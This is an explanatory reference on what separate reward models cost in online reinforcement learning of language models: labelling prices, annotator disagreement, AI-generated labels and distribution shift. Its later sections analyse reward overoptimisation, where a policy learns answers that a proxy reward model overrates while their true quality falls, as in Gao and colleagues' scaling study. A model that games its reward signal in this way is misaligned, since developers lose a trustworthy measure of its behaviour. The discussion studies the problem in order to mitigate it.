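# The cost of training separate reward models for online reinforcement learning

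## What a separate reward model does and where its costs arise

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores rather than on texts to copy. The model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method late in training, once the model can write fluently and follow instructions. In online reinforcement learning, the current version of the model writes each batch of answers, and the algorithm adjusts the model slightly before the next batch.

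A short program can score some tasks at almost no cost, for example by comparing the answer to a sum with an answer key or running code against tests. Summaries and advice can't be checked this way, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on answers that people or other models have labelled, and use its output as the score. The reward model adds expense, and keeping it accurate as the model being trained changes may require more labels and more training. Some researchers consider the expense prohibitive, especially when every step of a long answer needs its own score.

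### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. An answer sampled from a model is a *rollout*, and it is *on-policy* if it comes from the current policy. In each round of training, the policy samples several answers to each prompt in a batch, a reward model or a *verifier* (a rule or program that checks an answer) scores them, and the algorithm updates the policy. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used 256 prompts per round and four answers per prompt, so each round needed 1,024 scores.

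The algorithm updates the policy by comparing the scores of answers to the same prompt. Suppose two of the four answers score 1 and the other two score 0. One common rule subtracts the average of the other three scores from each score, so a correct answer gets 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/3 = −0.67. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) in the correct answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all four answers get the same score, every difference is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. A scorer is therefore useful only to the extent that it can tell good answers from bad ones among those the current policy writes, which may be very similar.

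In most other uses of reinforcement learning, the reward function is a fixed part of the environment. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that language-model training often replaces it with a learned model of human preferences. This gives designers more flexibility, but the learned model must be built and can be wrong. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which set the pattern for later projects, used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

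Verifiers avoid most of this work. In Cui and colleagues' mathematics runs, the verifier gave 1 for a final answer that matched the key and 0 otherwise. In their coding runs, it gave the fraction of tests that the program passed. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two limits of verifiers: they need problems with known answers or specifications, and most judge only the end of a solution. Reward models exist largely to overcome these limits.

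### From preferences to a score

An *explicit reward model* is a separate model that developers train on labelled answers, before or during reinforcement learning, to output a score. It is usually a copy of the instruction-following language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number.

The usual labels are comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt x and picks the better one, y⁺, over the worse one, y⁻. To turn such choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives in compact form. The probability that the annotator prefers y⁺ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

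P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2.0 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the predicted probability is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1.5, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70, so training adjusts the scores much more when the model has the pair in the wrong order. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on the difference between them. The loss therefore constrains only relative scores, and only for pairs in the data. The score for an answer unlike any labelled one is an extrapolation.

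When the label is "correct" or "incorrect" rather than a preference, developers train the reward model as a classifier, with a cross-entropy loss on each answer separately. Lambert uses the term *outcome reward model* only for models that predict correctness, while Liu and colleagues use it for any reward model that gives one score to a whole answer. The broader definition is more convenient for discussing cost, because correctness models need about one judgement per answer and preference models need about one per pair.

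### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

A policy that chases a learned score hard enough can reach answers that score well and are in fact poor, a failure known as overoptimisation. The standard precaution is a penalty on distance. The algorithm maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy and π_ref is a reference model, normally the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. In practice, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes, developers fold the penalty into the reward and use r(x, y) − β(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)). If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to write a certain answer, the logarithms differ by about 3, and with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.3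 from its score.

The optimal policy for this objective is exactly proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). If the reference model writes two answers equally often and their scores differ by 1.5, as in the example above, then with β = 0.5 the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring answer e³, or about 20, times as often as the other. With β = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. If the reward model ranks the two answers in the wrong order, the policy favours the worse answer by the same factor.

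With a heavy penalty, a less accurate reward model is therefore enough, because the policy stays close to the reference model, which in the standard pipeline also generated the answers that annotators labelled. However, the policy also improves less. Cui and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their experiments. Their update rule limited the size of each step, but no term in the objective kept the policy close to its starting point.

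### Outcome and process rewards

An outcome reward is given at the last token, and every earlier token receives zero. Cui and colleagues list three drawbacks: a solution that reaches the right result through faulty reasoning earns full reward, training needs more samples, and the algorithm cannot determine which part of a long answer deserves the credit. The last two get worse as answers get longer.

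A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of an answer, given the prompt and the steps before it. If a ten-step solution has an error at step seven, an outcome label shows only that the answer is wrong, while process labels mark the first six steps as good and the seventh as an error. The training loss is the sum of one cross-entropy term per step. According to Lambert, the labels are customarily 1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an incorrect one.

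Besides the extra annotation, collecting such labels requires someone to decide where each step ends, and models differ in how they lay out their reasoning. The label also needs a definition. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels for whether a step is correct in itself from labels for how much it contributes to reaching the right final answer. The two can differ because, as Cui and colleagues observe, an incorrect step may help by ruling out an approach. The extra information also may not improve results. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, PRMs often do better than outcome reward models at picking the best of several finished answers, but their advantage in online reinforcement learning is less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes do better.

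### The claim in the PRIME paper

The claim under test comes from section 2.2 of *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (second version, September 2025). The paper introduces PRIME, a method that does not need a separately trained process reward model (PRM). To motivate it, Cui and colleagues name three obstacles to step-by-step rewards in online training. Process rewards are hard to define. Keeping a PRM up to date requires step labels on the policy's latest rollouts, which they call infeasible during online training. Explicit reward modelling also adds cost, because it requires "extensive annotation and broad data coverage".

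The third obstacle is the main one. According to Cui and colleagues, annotation must balance fit to the policy's own answers with generalisation when those answers shift. Fit requires labels on the policy's current answers, while generalisation requires labels across many other prompts and styles, so a developer who wants both needs more labels than either would take alone. Labelling each step raises the cost further.

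The paper makes a stronger claim about the cost of labelling steps than about the cost of labelling whole answers. Section 2.2 describes data collection for explicit reward models as "very costly", especially for PRMs, while the abstract and introduction apply the word "prohibitively" to process labels. The evidence could well support one claim without the other.

Section 2.2 of the PRIME paper contains no prices. The introduction gives one figure: estimating step labels by sampling takes about ten times as many rollouts as sampling whole answers. Cui and colleagues also note that DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory behind the R1 reasoning model, reached similar conclusions and kept PRMs out of its large-scale training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in an edition revised after PRIME appeared, repeats that step-level annotation at scale is "prohibitively expensive",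 but it is summarising PRIME and so adds no independent support.

Whether the cost is "prohibitive" also depends on who is paying. Large companies could afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. Lambert recalls that open research groups could not, and that this was partly why they long doubted the value of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### A cost account

It helps to split the total into parts that evidence can speak to one at a time. The following formula is this reference's own simplification and comes from none of the works cited:

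C = (1 + U) × N × L × p + G

- C is the total cost of having the reward model.
- U is the number of times the developer updates the reward model with fresh labels after the first training. It may be large because the policy keeps moving away from the answers that earlier labels covered.
- N is the number of answers labelled each time. It may be large because the labels have to represent the many prompts and kinds of answer that the policy may reach.
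- L is the number of labels per answer. It may be large because a PRM needs a label for each step, and a long solution has many steps.
- p is the price of one label, whether a person, another model or a sampling procedure supplies it.
- G is the computing cost of training the reward model and of running it to score rollouts.

As a hypothetical example of the first part, a developer who labels 50,000 answers once, with one label each, buys 50,000 labels. If the developer instead labels ten steps per answer and makes four later updates of the same size, the total is 5 × 50,000 × 10 = 2.5 million labels, or 50 times as many. When one comparison covers two answers, L is one half.

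There is a theoretical reason to expect N to matter. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an upper limit on the error that a reward model causes under the current policy. The limit depends on the reward model's error on its own training data and on a coverage coefficient that grows as the policy's answers depart from that data. If a type of answer makes up 1% of the labelled set and 20% of the policy's rollouts, mistakes on it count twenty times as much in the policy's training as in the reward model's own test. A low error on held-out labels is therefore weak reassurance, although an upper limit does not show that the damage will occur.

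The price p varies widely, and a cheap annotator can greatly change the total cost. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes runs in which a language model annotates the policy's attempts at multi-turn tasks inside the training loop. A training step took 512 seconds with a commercial annotator and 506 seconds with a small local one. Generating the policy's attempts took about three quarters of that time, so annotation was not the bottleneck. In runs that annotated only failed attempts, the number of calls per step fell from about 116 to 14 as the policy improved. These timings come from shared machines, and an earlier run on a congested service took 1,259 seconds per step. The timings also don't measure the money spent or the quality of the labels.

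Liu and colleagues provide the fullest published breakdown of these costs, dividing them into data construction, training, scoring and maintenance. The compute needed for scoring is the number of training rounds times prompts per round times rollouts per prompt times the compute per score. At 1,024 rollouts a round, 200 rounds require 204,800 scores. A reward model that outputs a number directly needs one pass over each answer. One that first writes a critique was about five times slower in fairly controlled comparisons and more than a hundred times slower in others. A process reward model can score all steps in a single pass, but if the developer runs it again on every partial solution, the compute grows roughly with the square of the answer's length.

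Updating the reward model also adds to G. In the PRIME runs, the reward model was the same size as the policy. Updating the reward model took 151 of the 680 seconds in each training step, and generating the rollouts took 282 seconds.

Labelling data for a PRM can take far more resources than training the model. Liu and colleagues cite HRM, a process reward model whose developers spent about 2,457 GPU-hours building step-labelled data by tree search and about 120 training the model. The 2,457 hours belong under N × L × p because they produced labels, even though no human annotator was involved. Counting only the training run would miss 95% of the total GPU-hours.

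The formula treats its terms as independent, but they affect one another. A broad first data set may reduce the number of later updates, so a larger N can lead to a smaller U. Cheap labels tend to contain more errors, so a developer may need more of them. A stronger KL penalty lowers both N and U by keeping the policy near familiar answers, but it also limits what the training can achieve.

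## The price of labelling whole answers

Comparing whole answers is the simplest case in the cost formula. Most of the money pays for people's reading time, and many of their judgements are left out of the training set.

### How developers produce a preference label

The chip company NVIDIA has published detailed accounts of how it collected its HelpSteer datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition. The researchers took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations and balanced the sample by topic, difficulty and language. Two models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. Three to five annotators then independently compared the two answers on a six-point scale, from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could also reject both answers as invalid.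 They could search the web but not use a language model. More than 6,400 people took part. Annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree, and annotators of code needed experience as software engineers.

After collection, the team dropped every pair that any annotator had called invalid. For each remaining pair, it averaged the three judgements closest to one another. If those three lay more than two points apart, it dropped the pair.

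Such filtering can remove a large share of the pairs. For the previous edition, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HELPSTEER2-PREFERENCE*, removed 10% of the pairs because the judgements were too far apart, then 22% of the rest because the judgements averaged out to a tie. About 70% of the pairs, 7,118 in all, survived both filters. Each pair had three to five judgements, so the team paid for about four to seven judgements per usable label.

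Filtering raised the annotators' agreement from 0.489 to 0.878 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Part of that rise is automatic, because the filters remove the pairs on which people disagreed.

Companies that buy labels from a vendor face similar waste. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, with the first weeks spent adjusting the instructions. Buyers discard more of the early batches and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. He puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000. Buyers also want comparisons of answers from a recent version of their own model, so they can't simply postpone a delivery.

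### What one comparison costs

Reading time depends heavily on the material. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 evaluators on 100 items from each of two chat datasets and found a mean of 56 to 57 seconds per judgement. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) measured 419 seconds per comparison for long answers to deliberately difficult questions. At $15 an hour, wages come to about $0.24 per judgement in the first study and $1.75 per comparison in the second, before the vendor's overheads.

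Published prices for human comparisons mostly fall between those two figures:

- In 2023, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) cited an earlier estimate of three minutes, or $0.75, per evaluation.
- The same year, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated $0.67 per comparison from list prices.
- In 2024, *HRLAIF* (2024) gave ¥6.3, or a little under $0.90, for a pair with three annotators.
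- In 2025, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, reported $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, for 10 seconds to five minutes of work.

Lambert puts the 2026 price higher, at $1 or more per comparison and sometimes above $10 per prompt. He gives no source. The estimates may differ mainly because they count different things. If one judgement costs $0.75 and a usable label takes four to seven of them, the label costs $3 to $5.25. Specialists also charge more than general annotators.

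AI labels were already much cheaper than human labels in 2023, at $0.05 per evaluation in *Verbosity Bias* and $0.06 in Lee and colleagues' estimate. Lambert now puts them below $0.01, while human prices haven't fallen. The gap is similar for simpler labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people classified TikTok comments for $0.083 each, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about $0.001 each. Comments are much shorter than pairs of chatbot answers, so these prices are a lower bound for preference labels.

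Because reading takes most of the time, a developer can sometimes get more training data from each reading. In the text-span experiment, annotators who also marked the passages they liked and disliked needed 455 seconds instead of 419. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, and each rewrite formed a new pair with the original, so one reading yielded about 10.4 training pairs instead of one. Those pairs share the same text and depend on the quality of the rewrites, so they are less useful than ten independent comparisons. The added time depends on how annotators give their reasons. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, evaluators explained their judgements aloud, which took about five times as long as the judgements themselves.

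### How many comparisons developers use

Public preference datasets range from a few thousand pairs to tens of millions. The largest, SynPref-40M, was used to train Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of open reward models. Lee and colleagues experimented with the OpenAI summaries and the Anthropic chat data in the table.

| Data | Size | Who or what made the labels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries (2020) | 92,000 pairs | Human annotators |
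| InstructGPT (2022) | 33,000 prompts | Human annotators |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless chat (2022) | Two sets of over 40,000 pairs | Crowd-workers |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 7,118 pairs after filtering | Three to five annotators per pair |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs, including ties | Three to five annotators per pair, some of them specialists |
| SynPref-40M (2025) | 40 million pairs, 26 million after curation | Existing public labels, which people checked in part and models checked at scale |

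The leading laboratories don't publish how much preference data they have collected recently. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with its full human preference data and the method of collecting it. He names the HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases of human preference data.

At the 2023 prices from Lee and colleagues, the 92,000 summary comparisons would cost about $62,000 to label with human annotators and $5,500 with a language model. The 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference represent at least 121,000 judgements, which would cost about $91,000 at $0.75 each. The real cost was probably higher, because this estimate leaves out specialist pay and discarded pairs. A single round of labels on whole answers is therefore prohibitive for many academic groups, but it fits the large-company data budgets that Lambert recalls.

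### What disagreement does to the price

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much disagreement between annotators adds to the cost. Suppose one answer in each pair is truly better, and every annotator picks it with the same probability q, independently of the other annotators. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

a = q² + (1 − q)²

which rearranges to

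2a − 1 = (2q − 1)²

If a vote for the better answer counts as +1 and a vote for the worse one as −1, the average vote is 1 for perfect annotators and 2q − 1 for annotators who pick the better answer with probability q. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so a signal half as strong needs about four times as many votes. A noisy label therefore carries roughly (2q − 1)² of the information in a clean one, which equals 2a − 1 if a is the probability that two independent annotators agree.

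If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, each is right about 84% of the time. The developer then needs 1/(2 × 0.73 − 1) = 1/0.46, or about 2.2, times as many labels as if every label were correct, which raises the effective price of a $0.75 judgement to $1.63. The multiplier depends somewhat on how one measures information. Measured in bits, each label carries 0.36 of the information in an error-free one, so the multiplier is about 2.75.

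The model treats all pairs as equally hard, but some are harder than others. Suppose annotators agree on 96% of the pairs in one half of a dataset and on 50% in the other half. Overall agreement is again 73%, but labels in the first half carry 0.92 of the information in a clean label, and labels in the second half carry none. A developer who drops the second half loses no information, which is the best argument for filters like NVIDIA's. The argument is weaker if the hard pairs are hard only because their answers are close in quality, since the reward model has to tell such answers apart during training.

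Annotators' errors also aren't independent. Lambert lists several shared habits, including judging an answer by its opening and favouring long or heavily formatted answers. When two people both choose the longer but worse answer, the formula counts their agreement as a sign of accuracy. More labels from the same people would then make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

Some disagreement between annotators reflects different preferences rather than error. One reader may want a short answer and another a thorough one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) therefore keeps the share of annotators who preferred each answer instead of reducing the votes to one winner, so the reward model can learn a 60–40 split. In such cases, the formula has no "clean" label to use as its standard.

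Taken literally, the model also implies that paying several annotators to judge the same pair is a poor use of money. With q at 0.84, a majority of three annotators is right 93% of the time, and the resulting label is worth 0.74 of a clean one. If the three judged different pairs instead, their labels would together be worth 1.38 clean ones.

Results that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite suggest that this calculation undervalues quality control. Models with 70 billion parameters trained on Anthropic's crowd-worker data, the volunteer dataset Open Assistant or the first HelpSteer set scored no more than 60% on a hard chat test, where guessing scores 50%. A model of the same size trained on HelpSteer2, which had stricter quality control, scored above 80%. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so quality control may not explain the whole difference.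 Still, a difference like this would be expected if many of the errors in cheap labels are systematic, since collecting more labels doesn't remove such errors.

### What AI labels save and what they bring in

Lee and colleagues at Google ran the most direct comparison of human and AI labels among these studies. They gave PaLM 2, a language model, a prompt with two answers and recorded the probability it assigned to each being better. They did this twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and averaged the results. They then trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels, and used each to train a policy.

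| Task | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels | Policy result, human labels | Policy result, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | Beats baseline 73% of the time | Beats baseline 71% of the time |
| Helpful chat | 76.0% | 67.8% | Beats baseline 64% of the time | Beats baseline 63% of the time |
| Harmless chat | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% of answers harmless | 88% of answers harmless |

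Human judges rated the policies, and the small differences on the first two tasks weren't statistically significant. The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate at predicting human preferences, yet the policies they trained were as good or better. The accuracy test favours human labels to some extent, because its correct answers came from the same source as the human training labels. But accuracy was also a poor predictor of policy quality when only AI labels were compared. A simpler labelling prompt gave a more accurate reward model for summaries (77.9%) but a worse policy. The savings in this experiment seem to have reduced quality little, at least for short summaries and chat with 2023 models.

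AI judges have biases of their own. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the largest PaLM 2 model still chose the same position 18% of the time, and the smallest did so 56% of the time. Asking in both orders reduces this position bias but doubles the number of calls. *Verbosity Bias* warns that a judge that prefers long answers can train the policy to write overly long ones. Language models also tend to prefer their own writing. This matters less when both answers come from the same policy, but it can distort a dataset that mixes answers from many models.

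In *HRLAIF*, a basic AI labelling method was much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. A multi-stage method for multiple-choice and mathematics problems raised overall accuracy by 9.75% and increased the cost of labelling nine answers to a prompt only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. A developer can average out the noise in human labels by buying more of them, but buying more labels from the same AI judge doesn't reduce its bias. High agreement between repeated AI judgements is therefore weak evidence that they are correct.

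A related worry is that the labels can only be as good as the judge that produces them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues make this argument about datasets labelled by GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, well below the best reward models trained on human labels. The paper adds that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of GPT-4-labelled data.

The evidence for a strict ceiling is mixed. In the summary experiment, a policy trained with a judge of its own size beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for a policy trained with the much larger judge. A reward model may also average out a judge's random mistakes, although it will learn the systematic ones. Laboratories evidently still value human annotation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring human specialists to do it, despite having the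 strongest models. In some research that Lambert reviews, the best results came from sending the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

### Whether careful selection can replace volume

Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested such a combination at large scale. People first labelled a small set of pairs with the help of search engines, code execution and language models. The team trained a reward model, found the human-labelled pairs it got wrong, and retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each from a public pool. Language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with related human judgements in the prompt as examples, so one human label could guide many AI labels. After eight rounds, the team applied the process to tens of millions of pairs without further human work. A pair needed no new annotation if the reward model already agreed with its existing label.

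In these results, selecting pairs carefully helped more than adding more of them. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on the initial model. About 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair mixture, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The human work seems to have mattered most. In a test on one round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average benchmark score, which could be chance, while human filtering added 2.3. The quality of that work mattered too. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, while the full procedure, which included notes on each task and outside tools, raised it to 74.2.

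However, these results don't show that a developer can do without large amounts of data. The team selected the 290,000 pairs from a much larger collection it had already gathered and filtered, so the cost of finding them should be counted too. Scores also kept rising as the team added more curated data. The final 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, a harder test of reward models. Of the models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference that output a score directly, the best had 70 billion parameters and scored 82.4%. Models that first write out a judgement did better with the same data. The two projects differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but more data evidently still helps when the labels are good.

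The low cost also depends on other people's spending. Liu, Zeng and colleagues drew on more than 40 public sources, whose creators had already paid for the answers and the first labels. A developer working on a specialised task or a less common language may find no suitable public data. The answers in public data also come from other models, so a reward model can rate them accurately and still misjudge answers from the policy it has to train.

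## Why a fixed reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes

Even labels on the policy's own answers go out of date. In the standard pipeline, they cover only answers the policy wrote before reinforcement learning, and the reward model then stays fixed. Every update changes how the policy writes, so the reward model scores answers that look less and less like the labelled ones. This is an example of distribution shift.

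### Why unlimited data may not help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why labeling more of the initial policy's answers can fail to keep the reward model accurate, however many labels the developer buys.

Let θ stand for the reward model's parameters and L_π(θ) for its average Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of answers from policy π. The developer samples pairs from the initial policy π₁ and minimises the loss on them. As the number of pairs grows without limit, the result approaches the best possible fit to π₁:

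θ° = the θ that minimises L_π₁(θ)

By update i, however, a different policy πᵢ is writing the answers. The best parameters for scoring those answers are

θ* = the θ that minimises L_πᵢ(θ)

By definition, no other parameters have a lower loss on πᵢ's answers than θ*, so

L_πᵢ(θ°) ≥ L_πᵢ(θ*)

The two sides are equal when πᵢ = π₁, which is typically true only for the first update. After that, the reward model is usually worse than it could be, and more pairs from π₁ only bring it closer to θ°, so the estimate is statistically inconsistent. This also affects the policy updates, because the algorithm computes them from the reward model's scores.

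The argument assumes that the reward model can't represent the true reward exactly. If it could, the true reward would give the lowest loss under every policy, and θ° would be as good as θ*. The assumption is realistic for human preferences. However, the inequality doesn't give the size of the gap, which may be negligible for a very flexible model. Ackermann and colleagues use importance weighting to reduce the gap, giving more weight to labelled pairs that the current policy is likely to generate.

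### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that an answer is a single number a, such as its level of detail, and that its true reward is

r(a) = a − a²/2

More detail helps until a = 1, where the reward peaks at 0.5, and hurts after that. Suppose also that the reward model can only be a straight line, and that the initial policy's answers are spread symmetrically around 0. The least-squares slope is

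Cov(a, r(a)) / Var(a) = 1 − Cov(a, a²) / (2 Var(a)) = 1

because a and a² are uncorrelated when the spread is symmetric around 0. The height of the line has no effect on training, so let it give a score of 0 at a = 0. At a = 2, the line predicts a reward of 2, while the true reward is 0. A new line fitted to answers around a = 2 would have a slope of −1, so it would push the policy in the opposite direction. More samples around 0 would only confirm the slope of 1. Fitting the line to Bradley-Terry comparisons gives a slope slightly below 1 and the same mistake.

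The table shows a policy whose answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their mean moves from 0 to 2 as the policy follows the first line. The last column shows how often that line picks the better of two answers from the current policy.

| Centre of the answers | KL divergence from the start | Predicted gain | True gain | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.8% |
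| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 92% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 8% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.2% |

The predicted gain rises steadily, while the true gain peaks and then falls back to zero. At the end, the reward model would still be 99.8% accurate on held-out answers from the initial policy.

Broader data wouldn't fix this reward model. If the developer labelled answers spread symmetrically around 1, the fitted line would have a slope of 0, so every answer would get the same score and the policy would get no training signal. The developer needs to use a more flexible model or fit a new line each time the policy changes.

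Ackermann and colleagues ran a similar experiment in two dimensions, with a true reward that had many peaks and a reward model with only four hidden units. The reward model was accurate on the initial policy's samples, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved. The true reward rose at first and then declined.

### Limited capacity and limited data

A more flexible reward model removes only one source of error. A quadratic model could represent the true reward in the example exactly, but with noisy labels around 0, its estimates further out would still be imprecise. If each label is a noisy score, the standard error of the estimated difference between a = 0 and a = 2 is about ten times that of the difference between a = 0 and a = 0.5. Estimating the first difference as precisely as the second would take about 96 times as many labels. More data from the initial policy would therefore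 reduce the error in this case, but slowly.

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources of error mathematically. Let ε be the largest error of the best model available, n the number of labels and C the largest ratio between an answer's probability in the new data and in the training data. For ordinary least squares, the squared error on the new data is at most of the order of

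C · ε² + C · (complexity of the model class) / n

The second term shrinks as n grows, although the shift means that C times as many labels are needed for the same reduction. The first term stays the same however large n is. Amortila and colleagues construct cases in which the error is that large. With ε = 0.05 and C = 20, the squared error can reach 0.05, while that of the best available model never exceeds 0.0025. They also present a fitting method that avoids this multiplication by C, so the error depends on the fitting method as well as on the model's limited capacity.

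These results apply to squared-error regression rather than preference comparisons, and they don't predict the size of the error for a language model. A KL divergence of 10 nats (units based on natural logarithms) implies that C is at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At ε = 0.05, the limit would then be about 55, far above the largest error possible when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

Limited data can lead to a poor policy even when the reward model's capacity is not limited. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) analyses a simplified case with a fixed list of possible answers. In that case, a policy that maximises the fitted reward approaches the best policy as comparisons accumulate, but it can be far from the best when there are few comparisons.

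Reinforcement learning also increases reward errors more than a random shift in the policy would, because it moves the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this shift exponential tilting, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty reweights answers by exp(score/β), which favours high-scoring ones.

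### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of the policy's answers at many points in training, which would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and used the gold model to score the policies' answers.

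*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is larger than the proxies to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. This design builds in the assumption behind Ackermann and colleagues' derivation.

Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons, kept 10% for testing and in most experiments optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

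R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β has nothing to do with the penalty weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

d_peak = e^(α/β − 1), with R(d_peak) = β · d_peak

With hypothetical values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, or a KL divergence of about 20 nats. It falls back to zero at d = 12.2, or about 148 nats. In general, the gain returns to zero at e times the distance of the peak.

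The team also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method the curve was R(d) = d(α − βd), exactly the form of the true gain in the one-dimensional example, where α ≈ 0.71 and β = 0.25. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after seeing all the data.

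Larger reward models had a lower β under reinforcement learning, while α hardly changed. The peak's location depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest reduction in β can have a large effect. In the hypothetical case, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from about 20 nats to about 106 and raises the maximum gain from 1.8 to 3.1.

More labelled data also gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation, though Gao and colleagues found no equally simple formula for its effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training longer on the same data helped much less than adding new labels. With 2,000 comparisons, the average validation loss was 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over those comparisons lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

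Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so a larger policy did not seem to need a better reward model. However, the team tested only these two sizes. A KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. It prevented some of the damage but did not improve gold reward at a given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. If the result holds generally, a developer who wants the policy to move further can't use a penalty in place of labels.

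Part of the shortfall probably comes from noise in the proxy score rather than from distribution shift. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed. Answers chosen for their high proxy scores will then tend to have high noise as well as high gold scores. If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, the gold score rises on average by only 80% as much as the proxy score. But it still rises, so this kind of noise can't explain a decline in the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, a reward model may learn "longer is better" from data in which this is true, then apply it to answers that are already too long.

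The experiment's main weakness is its gold model, which is a network of the same family as the proxies and so may share some of their mistakes. The gold model also can't capture cases where human labels fail to reflect what people want. The exact constants are therefore unlikely to carry over to human preferences, even if the shape of the curve does.

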